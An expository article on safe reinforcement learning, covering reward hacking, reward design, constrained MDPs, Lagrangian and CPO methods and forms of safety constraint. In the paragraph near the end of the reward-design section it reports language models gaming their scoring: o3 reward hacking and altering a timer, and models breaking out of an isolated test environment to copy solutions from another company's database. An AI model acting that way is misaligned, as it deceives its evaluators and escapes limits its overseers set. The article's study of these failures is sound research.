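A reward for progress can fail in the same way on the straight road. If the vehicle gets 1 point for each metre forwards and loses nothing for reversing, it can earn 10 points by driving 10 m forwards, reverse and do it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known faults of this kind to guiding rewards that don't have a particular form. The safe form assigns a potential Φ to every state and pays

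γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Without discounting, the payments around any closed loop add up to zero, so circling earns nothing. For the vehicle, Φ could be its position, which would make it lose a point for each metre it reverses. Rewards of this form don't change which policy is best, so they can speed up learning but can't supply a safety requirement that the rest of the reward lacks.

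Rewarding an agent based on a safety measure can also lead it to repeat itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) used a learning agent to look for weaknesses in a mobile robot's safety system. The reward added up the risk of the situations the agent created over time, and the agent learned to create moderately risky situations repeatedly instead of causing a collision. Ending the run when the agent stayed too long in the zone covered by the robot's laser scanner reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When each run was scored by its highest risk instead of the sum, the repetition disappeared from the test runs, and the agent found more collisions and more varied ones.

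A return differs from a path constraint in the same way. Whether a vehicle obeys a speed limit depends on its highest speed, but a return is a sum, in which many small terms can outweigh one large one.

### Small terms that add up

Designers often add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the middle of the lane. This is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers, including eight of the 10 they studied closely. None of those eight explicitly separated the shaping terms from the goal.

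The highway reward in the audit subtracts 10 points for a collision and adds 1 point per time step for driving at 80 km/h. If there are 30 time steps per second, as Knox and colleagues assumed, driving at that speed for a third of a second offsets the penalty for a collision. The car still has a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the run and the car can't collect any more points. But this deterrent weakens as the car nears the end of the track, until only the 10-point penalty remains.

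Other shaping terms discourage safe behaviour directly. One paper in the audit penalizes changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Only the racing game paper, out of the eight, discusses such a side effect. Its car doesn't take the best line through corners, partly because the reward function rewards staying in the middle of the track.

### Why trial and error hides the flaws

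Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the terms until they were satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

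Tuning a reward after watching test drives catches faults that the designer can see, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But a designer who watches 5 km of test drives won't notice that the reward permits a crash every 10.5 km.

A reward can also look sound because the learning algorithm is too weak to exploit it. With the flat penalty of 0.1, speeding raises the total reward only above about 11.1 m/s. An algorithm that starts with a lawful policy and changes it in small steps stays at 10 m/s, because slightly exceeding the limit lowers the total reward. The designer concludes that the penalty works, but an algorithm that explores more widely then finds the run at 14.14 m/s.

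Designers often make this kind of change after settling on a reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final policy for longer than the trial versions. Krakovna and colleagues warn more generally that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so correct specification matters more as algorithms improve.

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a small grid world in which an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Food and water are in different corners. Of the final rewards, 83% led to the right behaviour when the two corners were adjacent, but only 47% did so in both that layout and one with opposite corners, so testing only the adjacent layout would have missed the failures in the other.

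The usual mistake was to rate how good each situation is and forget that the program adds up the ratings. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The order is sensible, but the agent can collect 0.3 points on most steps by staying at the water, while a trip to the food risks thirst, which loses points on every step until the agent gets back to drink. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever. A designer who rates "driving fast but too close" slightly above zero makes the same mistake with a safety limit.

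The experts also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score in this task, so the experts could have used it as the reward, but 97% added guidance of their own.

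Language models now automate this process by writing the reward as code and revising it after each training run. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six such methods and finds that their high-scoring policies can be harmful. In a simulated care task, a robot scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward either left out a limit on force or gave it too little weight.

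Watching the robot might not have revealed this. The two raters' judgments of whether a policy had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark scores for simple manipulation (0.78), but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force that a video doesn't show. The study is small, and both raters were among its authors. Still, a person can't check a limit on force or speed by eye.

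### Whether constraints prevent it

Roy and colleagues present constraints as the alternative to adding a reward term for every requirement. A hard constraint removes the main trade-off in the driving audit, because no number of points for arriving can compensate for a crash. If some risk of a crash is unavoidable, the engineer has to state the acceptable probability, whereas a designer who sets a crash penalty of −10 may never calculate what probability that penalty makes acceptable.

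*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) provides some experimental support. In one experiment, an agent earned 3 points each time it moved onto a marked tile on a small track. It was supposed to go round the track, but it stepped back and forth on one tile and scored more than an expert who drove properly. The researchers then used the expert's demonstrations to train a neural network to recognize forbidden moves. When constraints ruled out those moves, the agent performed as well as the expert.

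This worked because somebody could demonstrate the right behaviour. Anwar and colleagues learn constraints from examples because many constraints are hard to write down. Learned constraints can also forbid too much. When they transferred constraints from one simulated robot to others, the constraints learned by two simpler methods prevented every violation, but the robots did worse at their tasks than robots with no constraints.

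An optimizer can also exploit a badly written constraint. If an engineer limits the vehicle's average speed to 10 m/s, the flat-out run satisfies the limit because its average is 7.07 m/s. The optimizer exploited a similar weakness when it produced plans that broke their limits between grid points.

The cost function may also be wrong. A constraint against collisions would probably have left the CoastRunners boat circling in its lagoon without hitting anything. Knox and colleagues point out that designing a cost function for planning is the same problem as designing a reward, so their checks apply to both. The checks are particularly useful for softened constraints, where the weight on a violation again determines how much improvement elsewhere can offset it.

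Errors in the model are harder to find. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which its simulator wrongly allowed. A trajectory optimizer that used the same simulator as its model could find the same motion, and the plan would satisfy every constraint. Even a small error matters when the best plan depends on it. If the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² in the model but the wet road allows only 1.8, the fastest plan still starts to brake 25 m before the mark, and the vehicle passes the mark at 3.2 m/s. A slower plan would have left room for the error, but the optimizer removed that margin to save time.

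Language models also exploit their scoring systems. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking*, in a machine-written summary updated in January 2026, reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 1–2% of task attempts by OpenAI's o3. The rate was 43 times as high when the scoring code was visible, and in some cases the model altered the timer that measured its performance. In a more serious case in 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in an environment isolated from the internet. OpenAI had intended the isolation as a hard limit, but the models got past it through an unknown flaw in the software that connected the environment to outside code libraries, and took the solutions from another company's database instead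 of solving the problems.

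## Constrained Markov decision processes

A designer can also keep a safety requirement out of the reward and give it a separate limit, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The standard account is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers a single controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput, and includes a chapter on controlling the flow through a queue. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) reports that CMDPs have since become the prevalent framework in safe reinforcement learning.

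### One reward and several budgets

At each step of a CMDP, the agent receives a reward r(s, a) and incurs one or more costs c₁(s, a), c₂(s, a) and so on. Each cost has a budget dᵢ. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximize J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to Cᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i

where E is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce.

For the vehicle, the cost could be 1 for every second above 10 m/s, with a budget of 1 s per run and no discounting. The designer then doesn't have to decide how much travel time a second of speeding is worth. The requirements in Roy and colleagues' video game, such as staying off lava 99% of the time, are just as easy to write down. But a budget is a soft constraint unless it is zero. With a budget of zero and a nonnegative cost, every run has to obey the limit.

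### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The return is a complicated function of the policy, because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits all the others. The problem becomes much simpler with a different set of unknowns. The occupancy measure of a policy is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This is the share of its time, with later steps counting for less, that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The shares add up to 1. For finite problems they determine every cost, as Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, recall, because the expected total of any reward or cost is just a weighted sum:

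(1 − γ) J(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

The CMDP is therefore a linear program, with ρ(s) as the probability of starting in state s:

maximize Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) subject to

- budgets: Σ x(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) dᵢ for every i
- flow: Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

The flow equations play the part that the equations of motion play in trajectory optimization. They require the time spent in each state to match the rate at which runs start there or arrive from elsewhere. (Kushwaha and colleagues print the budgets without the factor 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that version would let the agent spend 100 times its budget.)

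To read the policy from the solution, divide each share by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

This policy has the occupancy measure x. For any policy, even one that uses its whole history, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure, so the agent does not need memory to achieve the best return within the budgets. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the approach to infinitely many states, where the program has infinitely many unknowns and a computer can only approximate it.

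Because the program is convex, a solver finds the best policy or proves that no policy meets the budgets. However, the program requires the transition probabilities and has one variable for each state-action pair, so it suits small problems with a known model.

### Why the best policy may randomize

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes a fixed action in each state and is best from every starting point. A CMDP may have neither property. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows this with two states, left and right. Written with costs, his example is:

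| State | Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left | move right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | stay | 1 | −1 |

The budget is zero. The discount factor is also zero, so only the first step counts. Suppose 75% of runs start on the left. The runs that start on the right contribute −0.25 to the average cost, so x(left, move) can be at most 0.25. The flow equation gives the left state a total share of 0.75, so the agent should move with probability 0.25/0.75, or one third, and otherwise stay. Its expected reward is then 0.5, compared with 0.25 if it always stayed. Always moving would exceed the budget.

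In general, if a fraction β of runs start on the left and β is more than one half, the best probability of staying is

(2β − 1)/β

This is one third for β = 0.6 and 0.89 for β = 0.9. The policy depends on the starting distribution because runs that start on the right compensate for those that start on the left.

The vehicle with a budget of 1 s should randomize too, even though it always starts from the same state. Accelerating for the first half of a single stretch of τ seconds above the limit and braking for the second half saves τ²/20 seconds, so staying above the limit for 1 s on every run saves only 0.05 s. A flat-out run spends 4.14 s above the limit and saves 0.86 s. The vehicle meets the budget on average if it drives flat out on 24% of its runs and obeys the limit on the rest, which saves an average of 0.21 s. This is the best policy for the budget. Its average time is 14.79 s, and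 the vehicle reaches 14.14 m/s on about one run in four.

According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy that doesn't randomize. With one budget, the vehicle therefore needs only one random choice, between holding its speed and accelerating further when it first reaches 10 m/s.

Even so, Szepesvári points out that randomization is hard to justify in engineering, where people want to explain and reproduce what a system did. But excluding it can greatly reduce the reward. In his example, if 51% of runs start on the left, the best policy earns 0.98, and the best one without randomization earns 0.49.

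Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the problem much harder to solve. Feinberg proved in 2000 that determining whether any deterministic policy meets the budgets is NP-hard. If the agent may randomize, the same question can be answered with a linear program. Feinberg's proof treats the states as towns and the actions as one-way roads, and gives the agent one point each time it leaves its home town. Two constraints can fix the return at the value for coming home every N steps. With N towns, a deterministic policy achieves this only by visiting every town once per round trip, and finding such a route is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

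### The monitoring problem

A weighted sum of rewards can't always replace the budgets. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has to monitor two regions. It can go from a base between them to either region, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

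An optimal policy is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability at every step, which puts the agent in each of the three places a third of the time. To get this from a single reward, a designer might give 1 point per step at the base, w₁ points in the first region and w₂ in the second:

| Weights | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | spends half its time at the base, leaving too little for the regions |
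| w₁ above 1 and above w₂ | stays in the first region forever |
| w₂ above 1 and above w₁ | stays in the second region forever |
| Both exactly 1 | anything, because every policy scores the same |

No choice of weights guarantees that the agent divides its time as required. When both weights are 1, the required policy is optimal, but so is a policy that never visits the second region.

No reward based on the agent's location and action can guarantee that every optimal policy is acceptable, either. Whatever the reward, an ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, and in this problem every such policy breaks a requirement.

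The result depends on what the state includes. An agent that kept track of its position in a six-step cycle could spend one step at the base, two in the first region, one at the base, and two in the second region, and so meet both requirements without randomizing. A designer who added that position to the state could teach the cycle with an ordinary reward. Szepesvári makes the same qualification in his general statement that a CMDP can't be turned into an MDP with identical states and actions.

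### The reward hypothesis

These examples bear on Sutton's reward hypothesis, that maximizing the expected sum of a single reward can capture every goal. Szepesvári concludes that it appears limiting for problems with constraints of this kind. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what it requires. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. Their theorem says that a reward and a discount factor, which may vary from step to step, can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

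- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, though they may tie.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, mixing both with the same third option in the same proportion doesn't change this.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

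The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth makes it possible to compute the reward from the latest step alone.

A CMDP can break independence. In Bowling and colleagues' example, two choices between L and R produce four histories:

| History | Reward to maximize | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
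| RR | 0 | 1 |

The average of the second reward must not be negative. Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A is better because it averages 0 on the second reward and is permitted, while B averages −1 and is not. If each is replaced with an even chance of itself or RR, both mixtures are permitted, but the preference reverses because the mixture with B averages 0.5 on the first reward and the mixture with A only 0.25.

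CMDPs can also break continuity. A is better than a mediocre permitted option, but mixing even the smallest chance of LL into A makes the mixture infeasible and therefore worse than that option. No mixture of A and LL ties with it. The paper's example calls RR infeasible, which contradicts its own table, but the argument works with LL instead.

Bowling and colleagues present this as a statement of the hypothesis's conditions, not as a refutation. A goal that breaks independence makes the acceptability of one run depend on what happens in others. That seems strange for a speed limit, because few people would excuse a run at 14 m/s on the grounds that the previous three were lawful. But a limit on a factory's average emissions is meant to let low emissions at one time offset high emissions at another. The hypothesis therefore has a real exception, which comes from budgets on averages. As Massiani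 and colleagues' theorem showed, a large enough penalty can represent a limit with no allowance for violations, at least in deterministic systems.

### Learning the multiplier

When the transition probabilities are unknown or the states too numerous, most learning algorithms use the Lagrangian. For one budget it is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. For a fixed λ, the best policy is the solution of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. This is a penalty with weight λ, but the program adjusts the weight. After training a policy, it measures the average cost and updates

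λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(π) − d))

with a small step size α. If the policy overspends, the penalty rises, and if it underspends, the penalty falls.

With the vehicle's 1 s budget, the program starts at λ = 0 and finds the flat-out policy, which exceeds the budget by 3.14 s. If α is 0.01, each such round adds 0.031 to λ. After seven rounds λ is 0.22, above the threshold of 0.207 at which a flat penalty makes the vehicle obey the limit. The next policy obeys it and is 1 s under budget, so λ falls by 0.01 per round until the flat-out policy is best again. From then on, about one round in four produces the flat-out policy. The average violation time over the rounds meets the budget, but no single round produces a policy that violates the limit for 1 s.

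In practice, programs rarely train a policy to completion for each value of λ. They alternate small steps on the policy and the multiplier, usually with the multiplier changing more slowly. Szepesvári argues that the policy should be the slower of the two. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions, where the agent should take the first action half the time. When the multiplier was slower, the policy kept swinging between always taking the first action and never taking it. When the policy was slower, it settled at one half, though with worrying oscillations on the way. He adds that he hasn't seen a complete analysis of this method.

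### Zero duality gap

For each λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the return of any policy within the budget. The dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest such bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best return actually possible. In the vehicle's case, where the return is minus the travel time, a policy that meets the budget can't have an average time below the smaller of

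15 − λ and 14.14 + 3.14λ

The two expressions are for the lawful and the flat-out policy. The bound is tightest at λ = 0.207, where both expressions equal 14.79 s. The best randomized policy has exactly this average time, so the gap is zero. Without randomization, the best time within the budget is 14.95 s and the gap is 0.16 s.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds in general if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget (Slater's condition). The proof uses the facts that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, and that returns and costs are linear in the occupancy measure. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budgets, which together with Slater's condition rules out a duality gap. Altman's *Constrained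 Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* had already shown that, under suitable conditions, the corresponding linear programs have no gap.

A speeding budget of zero doesn't satisfy Slater's condition, because no policy can spend less than zero seconds above the limit. Finite problems don't need the condition, since a linear program with an optimal solution has no duality gap. But the theorem does assume a single fixed set of transition probabilities, though the learner may have to discover them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a gap appears when the designer knows the probabilities only to within a range and wants the budget to hold in the worst case.

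Paternain and colleagues also bound the loss from using a neural network instead of an arbitrary policy. If the network can approximate any policy to within ε in every state, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that most networks in use can't approximate every policy, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network couldn't represent the vehicle's best policy, which chooses only between full acceleration and none.

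In their test, an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When the program found the exact best path for each multiplier, the gap practically disappeared. With a single learning step per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. With a very coarse representation of the policy, the agent failed to learn the task.

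### Why the final multiplier isn't enough

Zero duality gap means that the right multiplier gives the right value, but training with that multiplier may still give the wrong policy. At λ = 0.207, the vehicle's lawful policy, its flat-out policy and every mixture of the two have the same score, so a learning program may return any of them. In the monitoring problem, the optimal multipliers are both 1, and every policy ties. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the optimal policies always maximize the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but other policies may maximize it too.

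Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every strategy breaks even on average, so a player can't work out their own best strategy from the opponent's.

The multiplier was more informative in the trajectory optimization example. With μ = 0.5, the vehicle's Lagrangian, T(v) + 0.5(v − 10), curves upwards and has a single minimum, at 10 m/s. In a CMDP, the objective and constraints are linear in the occupancy measure, so the Lagrangian is flat between any two tied policies. One of the remedies Szepesvári mentions is to add a curved penalty, as an augmented Lagrangian solver does.

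The difficulty doesn't arise if the Lagrangian has only one best policy at the optimal multiplier, but it does whenever the CMDP's best policy has to randomize. In that case, averaging the policies from all rounds would work, but the designer would have to store every network, because averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour.

### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this problem by continuing to update the multiplier λ after training. They treat λ as an extra state variable and train one policy π(a | s, λ) on many values of λ, each with its own weighted reward. The deployed agent measures its costs over a short period, updates λ by the same rule as before, and then follows the policy for the new λ.

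In the monitoring problem, the multiplier for each region grows while the agent neglects that region. Once a region's multiplier exceeds 1 and is the larger of the two, the policy sends the agent there and keeps it there until the multiplier has fallen. The multiplier is in effect a record of how far behind the agent is, much like the position in the six-step cycle. The agent never follows the optimal policy at any point, but overall it spends the right share of its time in each region.

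The theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement with some margin, that the rewards and costs are bounded, that each measurement is correct on average, and that training has found the best policy for every λ. Under these assumptions, the agent meets every requirement on long-run average with probability 1, though not necessarily in any particular minute. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size for the multiplier and B bounds how far a single step can be from the required average.

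The standard method, which keeps training the policy while the multiplier changes, also meets the requirements on average if training never stops, but the policy reacts late to changes in the multiplier. In a run of 400,000 short trials, one region's multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 trials, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000 because it had to relearn the other behaviour, and the agent neglected the region in the meantime. With the multiplier in the state, the policy switched in the same trial.

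### Constrained policy optimization

Policies trained with Lagrangian methods usually exceed their budgets early in training, while the multiplier is still too small. This matters on a real robot, though not in a simulator. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, that is designed to keep the policy within budget at every update.

CPO estimates from recent runs how a small change in the policy would affect the return and the cost. It uses the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better the expected return becomes if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, compared with following that policy throughout. The cost has its own version, A_c. The new policy π′ solves

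maximize E[(π′(a | s)/π(a | s)) A(s, a)]

subject to C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[(π′(a | s)/π(a | s)) A_c(s, a)] ≤ d

and D(π, π′) ≤ δ

Here E averages over the states and actions of the current policy π, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two policies' action probabilities are. The last condition defines a trust region, which is necessary because the estimates come from π and become unreliable for a very different policy.

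The algorithm resembles sequential quadratic programming but uses data instead of a model. *TRC* (2023), which builds on CPO to limit the average cost of the worst runs, explains that the program uses linear approximations of the objective and the budget constraint, and a quadratic approximation of the divergence.

CPO's guarantee is that the new policy's cost exceeds the budget by at most

√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

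where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from using the new policy for one step. The bound is very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it is 1,400 times ε, so if ε is 0.01 s of speeding, the bound permits an excess of 14 s. It also applies to the exact solution of the update, which CPO only approximates. Recent work such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from this algorithm and its bound.

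### How closely the algorithms keep to their budgets

Bounds of this size guarantee little about any particular task, so experiments matter more. In early results from Safety Gym, a benchmark that Massiani and colleagues cite, penalty methods did better than constrained algorithms.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues report better results for their method on a larger version of the monitoring problem. The agent moves around a square with four regions and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. After a million training iterations, they ran the agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each. Every run met all four requirements, most of them by a good margin. The task is easy in one respect, because the requirements take up only half of the agent's time and it has no other reward to pursue.

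Newer theory also covers the violations that occur while the agent is still learning. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, consider an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities and is never reset. Updating the multipliers keeps changing the reward, which complicates the analysis, so their algorithm adds the accumulated violation to the state instead. With high probability, both the total violation and the reward lost compared with the best policy are at most of order √T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. The previous best rate for a computationally efficient algorithm was T^(2/3), proved for a related class of problems.

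Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the new rate corresponds to an average violation of 0.001 per step instead of 0.01. But later steps below the limit can cancel earlier violations in the total, so it doesn't show how large the worst violations were. The algorithm is also efficient only in theory. The number of arithmetic operations grows as S²A T^(5/2) for S states, A actions and T steps, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ for ten states, two actions and a million steps.

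## What a limit on expected cost leaves out

A CMDP's budget limits total cost over time, averaged over runs, whereas a speed limit applies at every moment of every run. This is why critics say CMDPs aren't expressive enough for safety, and they are right about most budgets. The criticism doesn't apply to a budget of zero, which causes different problems.

### Averaging over runs

With an average budget of 1 s of speeding per run, the vehicle's best policy is to drive flat out on about 24% of its runs, speeding for 4.14 s on each, and obey the limit on the rest. A designer who set this budget probably intended milder violations.

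The best policy concentrates its speeding in fewer runs because speeding for four seconds in one run saves four times as much as speeding for one second in each of four runs.

If every run can spend at most 1 s above 10 m/s, the best policy is to accelerate to 11 m/s and brake back to 10 m/s within that second. Each run then takes 14.95 s. But limiting the time above 10 m/s in every run still doesn't limit the speed at any moment. A vehicle that could accelerate and brake at 20 m/s² would reach 20 m/s within that second.

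### Averaging over time

Most algorithms discount costs as well as rewards, so later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 (50 s into a run at ten steps per second) uses only 0.7% of the budget it would use at the start. If each violation has a cost of 1 and the budget is 1, an agent that violates the limit in the first step has no budget left for another violation, but an agent that stays within the limit until step 459 can violate it at every step from then on.

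The designer can give the costs a separate discount factor, closer to 1. However, the reward minus the weighted cost is then no longer an ordinary reward, so the usual Lagrangian method doesn't apply directly. Several discount factors can also make the problem hard to solve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* recounts Feinberg's result that checking feasibility is NP-hard for problems with m states and 2m − 1 constraints that all have different discount factors.

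A limit on the expected cost of a whole run can also permit a bad continuation, because low costs earlier in the run, or on other runs, can offset it. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people. Its expected risk was acceptable when it set off, but the risk that matters at the passage is the risk from there on. They therefore require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history that can occur.

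This changes what the agent has to remember. In one of the paper's examples, half the runs start in state 1 and half in state 2, and both lead to state 3, where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The future cost may be at most 0 from state 1 and at most 1 from the other two states. The agent can therefore take the action only in runs that started in state 2, and if it chooses actions based on its current state alone, it can never take it. In an ordinary CMDP, memory gives no such advantage.

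Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard here, while an algorithm can compute a nearly optimal policy with memory in polynomial time. Their constraint still limits only the average cost over possible futures, so the cost in any single future can exceed the limit.

### A budget of zero

If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, a CMDP forbids every violation except those with probability zero, such as one that occurs only in a gust of exactly one particular strength. The expected total can be zero only if every cost is zero with probability 1, because no run can have a negative cost that offsets a violation in another. Discounting doesn't change this, since a violation discounted to 0.7% of its original cost still adds to the total.

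A CMDP can express the vehicle's speed limit. But if gusts are normally distributed, every policy may have some chance of speeding, and then no policy meets a budget of zero. Robust MPC avoids this problem by assuming that disturbances are bounded, and the same assumption would make the CMDP feasible.

The difficulties start when a program has to learn the policy. Many guarantees for Lagrangian methods require Slater's condition, which fails with a budget of zero because no policy can have an expected cost below zero. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) write that strong duality is "very likely to fail" under strict constraints for this reason. That is too pessimistic for finite problems, where strong duality doesn't require Slater's condition.

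In other problems, the right multiplier may not exist. If the vehicle's cost is the square of its excess speed, added up over time, the multiplier λ acts as the weight of a quadratic penalty, and the vehicle will still speed a little however high the program raises λ.

With a cost of 1 for each second above the limit, the same loop works. Starting from λ = 0 with a step size of 0.02, each round driven at full speed adds 0.083 to λ. After three rounds λ is 0.25, above the threshold of 0.207, so the vehicle obeys the limit. Its cost is then zero, and λ stays at 0.25.

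This relies on a policy that never violates the limit. Many learned policies sample actions from a distribution that gives every action some probability, so their average cost stays slightly positive and λ rises in every round. Peng and colleagues use a similar weight that can only rise, and they set a maximum for it.

Training on samples can make violations rare, but it can't rule them out. Even 10,000 runs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the probability of a violation is below about 0.03% per run. Ruling violations out requires a model or some other knowledge of the system.

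### Seven ways to write the constraint

Researchers have written safety constraints in several other forms. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven:

| Constraint | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | speeds for 1 s per run on average |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | spends 10 time steps per run above 10 m/s on average |
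| Joint chance constraint | speeds at all on at most 1% of runs |
| Expected cost at each step | at any given moment, is speeding on at most 1% of runs |
| Total cost on every run | never speeds for more than 1 s in a run |
| Cost at every step, fixed limit | never exceeds 10 m/s |
| Cost at every step, varying limit | never exceeds a limit that changes during the run |

The last three must hold with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues say that one formulation can be transformed into another if the second can permit exactly the same policies. If the second permits only some of those policies, it is a conservative approximation of the first.

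Some of the transformations are simple. If each visit to an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the expected total cost equals the expected number of visits. A fixed limit is a special case of a varying limit.

A total for every run becomes a limit for every step if the agent keeps track of its remaining budget η:

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ)/γ

The run stays within its total budget as long as no step's cost exceeds what is left. Without discounting, a vehicle that has used 0.4 s of its 1 s budget has 0.6 s left. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounting effect described earlier makes an unused budget grow by about 1% per step, to 152 times its original size after 500 steps.

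Wachi and colleagues use the same idea to turn a limit on the expected total cost into a limit on the expected cost at each step, but their argument has a gap. Their limit for each step depends on the policy's own earlier costs, so it isn't fixed in advance. Suppose a run has two steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expected total may be at most 1. The agent may incur a cost of 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, or the reverse. Fixed limits that permit both choices must be at least 1 at each step, but then the agent could incur a total cost of 2.

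The survey's diagrams don't connect constraints on averages and probabilities with constraints that must hold on every run. But requiring an expected total cost of zero permits the same policies as requiring a total cost of zero on every run.

Wachi and colleagues advise choosing a constraint based on how much safety the task needs, since constraints that hold on every run are safer but usually reduce the reward. They also consider limits on single steps easier to handle than limits on totals.

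### From the number of violations to the chance of one

Joint chance constraints are common in control theory but awkward for reinforcement learning, because the probability of any violation isn't a sum over time steps. The usual solution is to limit the expected number of violations instead. Let N be the number of time steps in a run that violate the limit. In a run with a violation, N is at least 1, and in any other run it is 0. Averaging over runs therefore gives

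P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

A policy with an expected number of at most 0.01 thus violates the limit on at most 1% of its runs.

The bound is nearly exact when violations are rare and independent. With 100 steps and a 0.01% chance of a violation at each, the expected number of violations is 0.01, so the bound is 1%, and the actual probability of any violation is 0.995%. With a 1% chance at each step, the expected number is 1, so the bound is an uninformative 100%, while the actual probability is 63%.

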